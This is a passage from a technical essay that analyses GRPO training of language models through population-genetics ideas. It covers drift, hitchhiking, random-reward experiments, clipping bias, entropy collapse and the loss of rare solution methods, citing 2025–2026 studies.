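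A similar measurement for GRPO would vary the group size in a real language model. Rad and colleagues used eight rollouts per prompt in all their Python runs, so those runs cannot show how drift depends on $G$. Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, but to test whether accuracy would recover from a noisy checker. Larger groups also speed up learning because fewer of them lack a signal, so an experimenter would have to compare runs at equal accuracy. The most informative quantity would be the spread between repeated runs. Under drift alone, an eightfold increase in group size should cut the variance in a method's final share to about an eighth.

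## Behaviours that spread without being rewarded

Drift can make a useless habit common by luck, but such a habit can also spread systematically. Parents pass on long stretches of chromosome intact, so a gene variant with no effect can become common because it lies next to a helpful one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Each generation partly reshuffles its chromosomes, which gradually separates the two variants.

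In GRPO, the answer corresponds to the chromosome, because all its tokens carry the same advantage. In a group of eight with two correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose four answers use $n$ for the unknown and the other four use $x$, and the name makes no difference to the result. If both correct answers and two of the wrong ones use $n$, the advantages attached to $n$ add up to about +2.3 and those attached to $x$ to −2.3, so the update favours $n$. If $n$ appeared in one correct answer and three wrong ones, both sums would be zero.

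Let $h$ be the share of all answers that have a habit, and $h_{\text{right}}$ and $h_{\text{wrong}}$ its shares among correct and wrong answers. For large groups, the replicator equation with GRPO's advantages gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;(h_{\text{right}} - h_{\text{wrong}})$$

A habit therefore spreads if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, whatever the reason. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones use $n$, and the model is right a quarter of the time. The share of answers using $n$ then rises from 50% to 80% by the time only correct answers remain. Under the softmax-gradient flow, it could go on to reach 100% or fall to zero, depending on whether the leading correct mode uses $n$.

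The order of events within an answer also affects whether $n$ spreads by hitchhiking or by selection. If the model chooses algebra before naming the unknown, the name no longer affects the reward, and the pushes on $n$ and $x$ cancel on average. In that case $n$ spreads only because algebra does. But if the model writes $n$ first and is then more likely to choose algebra, writing $n$ raises the model's chance of success, so the update favours $n$ directly and its spread is partly due to selection.

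An experimenter could separate the causes by forcing the habit into some answers and out of others. If this changes the success rate, the habit is under selection. If it doesn't, but the habit was correlated with correct answers before training, the habit should spread by hitchhiking in nearly every run. If the habit has no effect on success and was not correlated with correct answers, it can only drift, and should become more common in some runs and less common in others.

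### Random rewards

Random rewards rule out both selection and hitchhiking, because no behaviour can be correlated with them. Only drift should remain, and the average over many runs should stay roughly where it started. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a result that seems to contradict this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Each rollout had a one-half probability of receiving a reward of 1, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, had risen 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a gain of 29.1 points from accurate rewards.

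Training with random rewards also raised the share of the model's answers containing Python code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. The model could not run this code, so it wrote out the output it expected. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. If those success rates had stayed fixed, the shift to code would have added about 10 percentage points to accuracy, roughly half the gain. Making the model open every answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

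Models without a useful coding habit did not benefit from random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, answers with code were correct less often than answers in words (39.9% against 61.5%). *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that on logic puzzles, accurate rewards reduced this model's use of code, while random rewards made no significant difference. This is consistent with selection against code under accurate rewards and no selection on it under random ones.

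Shao and colleagues also tried a reward that seems more likely to have caused hitchhiking. They gave a reward of 1 to any answer that put a final result in a box, right or wrong. Code use reached about 90% within roughly 15 steps, much faster than under random rewards, and accuracy rose by 13.8 points. Neither code nor correctness was rewarded, so both may have spread because they accompanied boxed answers. When the reward also required answers to contain no Python, accuracy stopped improving.

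### Clipping as a hidden bias

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Their 2025 preprint offered this as a hypothesis, and a February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. Clipping could take effect because they used each batch of rollouts for eight updates.

Under random rewards, updates that raise a token's probability and updates that lower it cancel on average. Clipping removes this balance because, once the probability has left the permitted range, only updates that bring it back take effect. Tokens that are already very likely can never reach the upper limit, so clipping can only make them, and the behaviours they are part of, more likely.

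When Shao and colleagues made a single update per batch, so that clipping never applied, the gain disappeared. Those runs also had only an eighth as many updates, which could explain the difference by itself. Removing the clip while keeping all the updates gave high accuracy for some random seeds and not for others, which is the kind of variation drift would produce.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on the same model and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it could get worse. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot provide a useful signal. The size ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because random changes mostly cancel over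 time while a consistent bias accumulates. At a ratio of 17, a bias that always pointed the same way would match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They define damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose compared with accurate rewards. (They leave out the division by the standard deviation.) With $n_c$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the average damage is

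$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

But this is the entire advantage that the correct answers would have received. The expected push towards them is therefore zero for both strong and weak models, and the average damage is the same whether two or 14 of the 16 answers are correct. The formula may help explain why some runs are steadier than others, but it does not explain a systematic gain.

### Contamination, and a test on fresh problems

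Another objection is that the model had seen the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem's text, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports no meaningful gain from random rewards on newly generated ten-step calculations, and argues that the training had led the model to retrieve memorized answers. In Shao and colleagues' own results, most of the gain from random and other uninformative rewards disappeared on a 2025 competition held after the model's release.

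Contamination would explain why amplifying an old habit raises the score, but not why training amplifies the habit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also relies on clipping to explain the amplification. Contamination cannot explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to a more selective mixture of data. Both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

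| Source of the stored answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on abilities the later checkpoint already had but did not fully use. The best runs are weak evidence about whether the change was neutral, since drift also produces a few large gains. Unbiased noise can also produce positive averages, which makes them weaker evidence against neutrality than they appear. Random rewards push logits up and down equally on average, but equal changes in a logit do not produce equal changes in a probability. If we treat accuracy as a single probability of 13.5%, raising its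 logit by 2 gives 54% and lowering it by 2 gives 2%, for an average of 28%. From 2.5%, the same two changes average only 8%. Noise alone could therefore produce a mean gain, and a larger one for the later checkpoint.

The same arithmetic makes the rise in code use harder to explain as noise. Starting from 65%, a change of 2 in log-odds gives 93% or 20%, depending on its direction, and the average falls to 57%. If code use consistently rises from that level, something other than noise must favour it. Shao and colleagues tried four non-zero reward probabilities, from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points each time. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four would be rises once in 16 attempts. This is suggestive but weak evidence against noise alone, and the five Python runs with an uninformative checker ($J=0$) barely moved on average.

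The random-reward experiments show that an update can favour some behaviours even when the reward does not, but they do not refute the idea that drift governs behaviours with equal rewards. Clipping is a plausible source of this bias, though its importance is unclear because the replications conflict.

### One format takes over

*Spurious Rewards* started with a finished model whose training data are not public. *Echo Chamber* used pretraining data chosen by its researchers, which makes it clearer where the competing behaviours came from. Two of the datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions in different styles of Python, and a third, OpenMathInstruct2, has solutions in words. One format became dominant in every mixture the researchers tried, under both GRPO and proximal policy optimization, although accuracy under GRPO often collapsed briefly during training.

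No single factor determined which answer format took over. One model with 150 million parameters started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. The TinyGSM answers were more accurate at first, and that format took over within the first pass through the problems. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data produced a model with a similar starting split. TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at first, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and overall accuracy fell. In most of the other mixtures, the format with the highest initial accuracy took over.

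In the first case, selection for accuracy seems to have overcome a numerical disadvantage of more than two to one. The second fits a pull towards the more common format, but that format would also usually win under pure drift. A larger model, with a billion parameters, fits neither pattern, because it came to answer in words even though at the start words were its rarest format and TinyGSM its most accurate. A format's fitness can change if training improves some formats faster than others, and the larger model probably had more room to improve at answering in words.

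One format won in each run, but it was not the same format every time. Because the runs started from different models, they can't show how often the same starting model leads to the same winner.

When one format takes over, its incidental features spread with it. TinyGSM programs typically begin with a note that repeats the question and contain no further comments. If TinyGSM takes over, these features become nearly universal, even if only the style of code helps. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone may show hitchhiking on a smaller scale. Its answers at first used both single and double quotation marks around the note, but settled on one kind during training. The choice cannot affect what the program computes, but in a single run, drift or a pull towards the more common mark would look the same as hitchhiking. Telling them apart would require knowing whether programs with the winning mark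 were already more often correct before training, and whether the same mark wins in repeated runs.

### Reinforcement on one prompt changes answers to others

Shared weights also let a behaviour spread to prompts where it gets no reward. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) call this semantic coupling in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* and demonstrate it with a small classifier that represents each animal as four numbers and chooses among the labels Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on the Persian, for 500 steps, and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". In every setting, one of these two labels eventually took over, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the takeover without preventing it, which matches the earlier calculation for plain gradient steps.

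Meanwhile, the classifier became worse at recognizing the Siamese, which did not appear during training. The decline was faster when the Siamese's features were more similar to the Persian's. In a linear classifier, a change in a label's score for the Persian carries over to the Siamese in proportion to the overlap between their features, which was 72% for the most similar pair that Fan and colleagues tested and 58% for the least similar.

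The simplest explanation for this result is that training selected against "Siamese", a wrong answer for the Persian, and the effect carried over to an animal for which that label was right. Fan and colleagues instead interpret it as collapse spreading from one input to another. The decline was faster with larger groups, perhaps because they more often contain both correct and wrong answers and so provide a signal at more steps. The result is good evidence that selection on one input can affect another, but weaker evidence on whether a loss of variety among correct answers also spreads.

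*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured the coupling exactly in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The model multiplied two single digits and answered with one of 100 two-digit strings, few enough to calculate every probability instead of estimating it from samples. On each of 64 prompts, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer.

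Each prompt had two accepted answers, one right and one wrong, that earned the same reward. The wrong answer initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the share increased in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average.

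The explanation lies in the subtraction of the mean reward. Suppose the checker accepts a fraction $V$ of the model's answers on every prompt, and accepts a particular string on a fraction $u$ of the prompts. The string's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is $1-V$ where the checker accepts it and $-V$ elsewhere. If the model gives this string equally often on every prompt, its average advantage is

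$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

With $V = 0.5$, a string that earns a reward on only one prompt gets a push of +0.5 there and −0.5 on each of the other 63. Because the prompts share weights, the 63 downward pushes can outweigh the upward one even on the prompt where the string earns a reward. Li and colleagues confirmed the role of shared weights: when they gave each prompt its own parameters, the number of prompts with the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

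By the same reasoning, a method that solves one unusual kind of problem but fails on most others can become rarer even where it works, unless the network can distinguish that kind from the rest.

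## Entropy collapse

In most GRPO runs, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution drops steeply soon after training starts and then stays low. Engineers call this entropy collapse and often treat it as the main sign that a model is losing variety. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, along with 76% of the gain in accuracy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a milder case, a model trained to answer questions with a search tool. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token in 250 steps. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural.)

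### The covariance law

Probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero, and differentiating the entropy of the modes gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{d\pi_i}{dt}\,\log\pi_i$$

Putting the replicator equation into this formula gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log\pi,\;A)$$

and putting in the softmax-gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\;\pi\,(A-\bar A)\big)$$

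Both covariances are taken over one draw from the policy. Entropy falls when the answers that earn above-average rewards are already common. Cui and colleagues derive both forms for individual tokens and credit Liu (2025) with the natural-gradient version. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves a more general form, in which the covariance is between the log-probability and its rate of change, whatever causes that change.

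Biologists know this kind of formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. If type $i$ has fitness $f_i$ and a trait value $z_i$, the population's average trait changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt} = \text{Cov}(f, z) + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{dz}{dt}\right]$$

The covariance is the effect of selection, and the last term covers changes in the trait within each type. If the trait is a mode's surprisal, $-\log\pi_i$, which is large for rare modes, then its average is the entropy. Each mode's surprisal changes with its probability, but these changes average to exactly zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the last term vanishes. The remaining term gives the covariance law for the replicator flow, with $\eta A$ as fitness. For the softmax-gradient flow, the fitness is $\eta\pi(A-\bar A)$.

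Reward can raise or lower entropy. Under the replicator equation, a small extra reward for one mode lowers entropy only if that mode's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy. If a model uses algebra 60% of the time, geometry 30% and guessing 10%, $H$ is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.41, so rewarding algebra lowers entropy and rewarding geometry raises it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in tokens. Reinforcing likely tokens or suppressing unlikely ones lowered entropy, and the opposite updates raised it.

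With a perfect checker and large groups, the law for the replicator flow becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \eta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;(z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average surprisals of correct and wrong answers. This is the earlier formula for a hitchhiking habit, with surprisal in place of the habit. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and ten correct ones 1% each, learning raises entropy from 0.56 to 2.30 nats. A fall in entropy is the usual result because pretrained models tend to favour correct answers on the problems they can solve. Cui and colleagues measured a covariance that stayed positive throughout training and was smaller on harder prompts, as this explanation predicts.

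The law describes the average effect of a small step and leaves out drift, which also lowers entropy. For $K$ modes that are not too rare, Wright-Fisher drift removes about $(K-1)/(2N_e)$ nats per step, where $N_e$ is the effective population size. With two modes and $N_e = 800$, that is about 0.0006 nats per step.

### Removing errors or losing methods

Suppose half of a model's answers are spread evenly over 100 wrong modes and the other half evenly over two correct ones. The entropy is 3.34 nats. If training removes every wrong answer and leaves the two correct modes equally likely, entropy falls by 79%, to 0.69 nats, even though the model has lost neither correct mode.

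The following identity, which *Not All Entropy Is Equal* uses for whole answers, shows where the entropy was:

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{right}} + p\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is again the probability of a wrong answer, so $1-p$ is the probability of a correct one. The term $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies within the correct and wrong answers. At the start, the three terms are 0.69, 0.35 and 2.30 nats, so most of the entropy comes from variety among wrong answers.

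If the two correct methods start at 60/40 instead of 50/50, entropy starts at 3.33 nats under both flows. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, entropy is 0.77 nats under the replicator equation, which keeps the 60/40 split, and 0.17 nats under the softmax-gradient flow, which has cut the second method to about 1% of the correct answers. An entropy curve alone can hardly show whether a method has disappeared, because about four fifths of the fall under the softmax-gradient flow also occurs under the replicator equation, which keeps both methods.

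Token entropy, which training software usually logs, is even less informative about methods. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of its token entropies, averaged over the answers the model writes. If the answers in Verma's run were about 1,000 tokens long, their total entropy fell from roughly 188 nats to 70. A choice between two equally common methods accounts for only 0.69 nats of this, or 0.0007 per token. Almost all the rest comes from wording, formatting and the details of each solution. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that the covariance at each token splits exactly when the vocabulary is divided into two groups, so engineers could measure how much of a fall in entropy comes from each group.

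Wrong answers also have higher token entropy than right ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in 12 trained models and found this difference in all 12, though it was statistically significant in only 10. When a model makes fewer mistakes, its average token entropy should therefore fall even if its correct answers are as varied as before.

### Does a model trade entropy for accuracy?

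Cui and colleagues found that, in runs without any measure to preserve entropy, accuracy $R$ followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with two constants fitted to each model and type of task. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The curve also stayed the same when they changed the training algorithm. They concluded that a model trades entropy for accuracy and reaches a ceiling of $b-a$ when the entropy runs out, though they warned that runs with other models or with data from another policy had shown different patterns.

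Selection offers a simpler explanation for this regularity. On any one prompt, entropy and accuracy both change as the wrong answers disappear. Algorithms that differ only in how strongly they weight right answers against wrong ones move the policy along the same path at different speeds, so they should produce the same curve. This explanation implies that the curve should no longer hold once something other than the reward changes the entropy, but it does not account for the curve's exponential shape.

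In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.0%, while entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.02 nats per token. In another run, they added an entropy bonus and adjusted its strength during training, which left entropy at 0.31. A curve drawn through the start and end of the ordinary run predicts an accuracy of about 25% at that entropy, but the model reached 45.4%. A large fall in entropy is therefore a common side effect of learning but not necessary for it.

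Entropy is also a poor guide when comparing training methods. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of problems on MATH-500, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. The smaller GTPO model still kept 84% of its effective number of correct solution methods. Each training method had only one run per model size, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but a strong link between entropy and accuracy should have been visible.

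Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, did find a link between entropy and performance when they looked at entropy over the whole run instead of at the end. Runs with higher cumulative entropy scored better, and the link was clearer on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, than on competition mathematics. They suspect that the Qwen3 models they used had already been trained so much on mathematics that there was little left to explore. That would also help explain why comparisons on mathematics benchmarks show so little benefit from entropy.

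### Testing the law

Cui and colleagues tested the covariance law on Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, both high at first and lower later. This is weak support for the law, since many quantities are large early in training and then shrink. They also replaced the log-probability of a whole answer with its average per token, which is not quite the quantity in the theorem.

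Jin and colleagues instead correlated the covariance with the measured change in entropy during training. They tested both forms of the law in five settings and found generally weak correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the law assumes plain or natural gradient steps, while their runs used AdamW, a version of Adam. Noise may also have contributed, since entropy changes little in one step.

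*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a much better result from a test that used the covariance between the log-probabilities and the actual logit changes between saved checkpoints. This covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

These results are compatible because they test different claims. The change in entropy follows from the change in the logits through the softmax, at least when the changes are small. That part of the law would hold even if the rewards were random. The claim that selection causes the fall in entropy also requires each token's logit to move in proportion to its advantage, or to its advantage times its probability. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor assumption for a network with shared weights and an adaptive optimizer.

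Verma's run is consistent with selection but does not test it. The log records the starting and final entropy, and the published curve interpolates between them. Without the covariance, or separate figures for right and wrong answers, we cannot tell what caused the fall in entropy.

### Clipping and rounding

When training reuses a batch for several updates, some of the fall in entropy comes from clipping, which affects rare tokens most. The upper limit stops training from raising a rare token's probability very far, even in a correct answer, which tends to lower entropy. The lower limit stops training from lowering a rare token's probability much further in a wrong answer, which tends to raise entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives both effects.

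DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.2. Jin and colleagues tried this and several other settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Every run except the one in the last row made four updates per batch. The accuracy figures are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Entropy (nats per token) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
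|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit at 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower limit at 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit at 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |

Raising one limit from 0.2 to 0.28 gave the model 30 times as much entropy with almost the same accuracy. Pass@64 tends to be higher in the runs with more entropy, but some of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that accuracy suffered both when clipping drove entropy towards zero and when it made entropy grow without limit.

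Clipping may also explain another of Jin and colleagues' results. They trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. The models reached similar accuracy (42.3% and 42.7%), but entropy ended at 0.015 in the first and 0.884 in the second. They attribute the collapse to positive advantages, because training on these raises the probability of the sampled tokens, and the model most often samples tokens that are already likely.

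That argument is incomplete. A rare token gets fewer increases than a common one, but each increase is larger. In a single update, the two effects cancel on average. In the theory of modes, training on only the right answers and training on only the wrong ones follow the same mean flow at different speeds. Repeated updates with clipping upset this balance. When advantages are positive, the upper limit cuts off the large increases of rare tokens, so common tokens gain. When advantages are negative, the lower limit cuts off the large decreases of rare tokens, so common tokens lose. This fits both runs, although shared weights or the optimizer could also have contributed.

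The software's number format also affects clipping. Petrenko and colleagues point out that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bf16, a 16-bit format, before computing the ratios used for clipping. They prove that this biases the ratios upwards on average. They also observed that tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than at full precision, which is the reverse of the effect of DAPO's adjustment.

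For a token with a probability of 1%, the rounding error in a single ratio can reach about 3%, but the average bias is only about 0.01%. The proven bias seems too small to explain much by itself. Still, when Petrenko and colleagues kept the log-probabilities at full precision and switched training to fp16, a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rounding on clipping, because they made both changes together and fp16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them.

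Entropy can collapse without any clipping. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared one update per batch with eight, using the same model and training problems as Jin and colleagues. In both cases, entropy fell from about 0.25 to almost zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps. Their one-update runs used a learning rate 2.8 times that of Jin and colleagues' one-update run, which may be why they lost more entropy.

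Entropy still tends to fall without clipping. Selection can explain this, at least on prompts where the model already favours correct answers, and drift adds to the fall. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the number of updates per batch, the clipping limits, the learning rate and the number format. These settings can even make entropy rise, so a collapse in one run is weak evidence of how GRPO behaves in general.

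### Keeping entropy up

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective. Under the replicator equation, the law then becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log\pi, A) + \eta\,\alpha\,\text{Var}(\log\pi)$$

The bonus always pushes entropy up, but the opposing effect of the reward changes during training. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the bonus acts alone. A fixed $\alpha$ can therefore be too weak early on and too strong later. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.001 or less had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy grow uncontrollably. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. Verma found no fixed bonus that held entropy steady in the search agent.

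Other methods adjust how strongly they encourage entropy during training. REPO, by Petrenko and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of each token's centred log-probability from its advantage, which raises the advantage of rare tokens. It doubles the multiple when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above. One version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus but needs less memory. ADAPO, from the same paper, adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit between 0.2 and 0.32. Both methods scored higher than the algorithms they modify. But raising entropy does not by itself favour correct answers, whereas a bonus given only to rare correct modes does.

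Cui and colleagues act directly on the covariance. For each token, they multiply the deviations of its log-probability and its advantage from their batch averages. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 3.1 across the top 0.2%. Those top tokens alone contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, twice its actual value, so the remaining tokens make a negative net contribution. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) also found that a small fraction of tokens dominated the covariance in a smaller model. This explains how changing the treatment of very few tokens can stop entropy from falling.

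Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' two methods, ignores the gradients of 0.02% of a batch's tokens, picked at random from those with high products. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest products, which keeps their probabilities close to those under the policy that generated the batch. Over seven benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 38.6% under GRPO to 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 45.8% to 50.3% and 52.2%. DAPO's higher clipping limit gave 38.8% for the smaller model and 47.2% for the larger one.

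Later comparisons are less favourable to Clip-Cov. In Jin and colleagues' runs, it kept entropy at 0.21, but its accuracy was 45.0%, the same as GRPO's. Ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages instead of by covariance, gave nearly the same accuracy (44.9%) but an entropy of only 0.06. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of six methods at 3 billion parameters, but its run at 7 billion failed late in training. Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers grew until they hit the length limit.

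Keeping entropy up helps most clearly when a model has to learn something new. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with DAPO or REPO kept improving. This is consistent with the slow recovery of rare modes under the softmax-gradient flow.

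## The loss of rare behaviours

Rare correct methods are the most at risk in group-relative training, because most groups contain no example of them. If a method has probability $\pi_m$, the chance that it is missing from a group of $G$ rollouts is $(1-\pi_m)^G$. For a method at 1%, this chance is about 92% with 8 rollouts, 85% with 16 and 53% with 64, and reducing it to 5% takes about 300 rollouts. Returning to the same prompt helps only a little. With groups of 8, 20 passes produce 160 rollouts per prompt, and a method that stays at 0.1% has an 85% chance of never appearing among them.

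A group that misses the mode matters only if it also produces an update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers but none from a particular rare correct mode. With $p$ again the wrong-answer mass, it is

$$(1-\pi_m)^G - (1-p-\pi_m)^G - p^G$$

If a mode has a 1% chance of being sampled and the model gets the prompt right half the time, the probability that a group gives a learning signal but doesn't include the mode is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 72% for groups of 32. It is lower for very small groups because they often give no signal, and for large groups because they are more likely to include the mode.

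### What happens to an unsampled mode

In the softmax model with one logit per mode, each rollout changes every logit. For mode $m$, the changes from the whole group add up to

$$\Delta\theta_m = \frac{\eta}{G}\Big[\sum_{i \in m} A_i \;-\; \pi_m\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\Big]$$

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the last term is zero. If no rollout belongs to mode $m$, the other term is also zero, and the mode's logit does not change. Reinforcing a single rollout lowers the logits of all the other answers, as Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, but the below-average rollouts in the same group raise those logits by the same total.

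The mode's share still changes, because the shares must add up to 1. For a small step, its relative change is

$$\frac{\Delta\pi_m}{\pi_m} \approx -\eta\,s\,(\bar\pi_{\text{right}} - \bar\pi_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, $\bar\pi_{\text{right}}$ is the average probability of the modes to which the correct rollouts belong, and $\bar\pi_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same average for the wrong ones. Suppose algebra has 50% of the probability, a rare correct method has 1%, and the remaining 49% is spread over 49 mistakes. A group with four algebra solutions and four different mistakes lowers the rare method's share by about 2.5% of its value when $\eta = 0.1$. Even if one of the four correct solutions used the rare method, its share would fall by 0.6%, because algebra's logit would rise three times as much.

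A mode can also gain probability when it isn't sampled. If one mistake has 90% of the probability, algebra 9% and the rare method 1%, a group with one algebra solution and seven copies of the mistake raises the rare method's share by 2.7%. Omission is therefore a form of drift, with no systematic direction. The occasional updates from groups that include the mode offset those from groups that miss it, and the average over all groups is the softmax-gradient flow. The systematic disadvantage of a rare correct mode comes from the factor $\pi_m$ in that flow.

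The same derivation also shows that, with a perfect checker, an update on fresh rollouts never lowers the logit of a correct mode or raises that of a wrong one. On an isolated prompt, the total probability of a correct answer therefore cannot fall, and neither can pass@k for any $k$.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a different result in *BroRL*. Their formula for the change in correct probability includes a term for unsampled tokens that can be negative and that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The term arises because they weight each sampled token by its own probability, so the updates to an unsampled logit do not cancel. Plyusov and colleagues use the same formula to show that unsampled correct answers can lose probability while correct answers as a whole gain it. GRPO's update does not include this weight, so a fall in total correct probability must have another cause, though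 unsampled correct answers can still lose probability through the shares, as in the algebra example.

### Extinct in practice

A softmax never eliminates a mode completely, but a mode is lost in practice if it is too rare to appear in the number of samples it is practical to draw. A mode with a probability of 0.27% has an even chance of appearing at least once in 256 answers, while a one-in-a-million mode has the same chance in about 690,000 answers. The rarer mode's logit also hardly moves during training, even if reward favours it.

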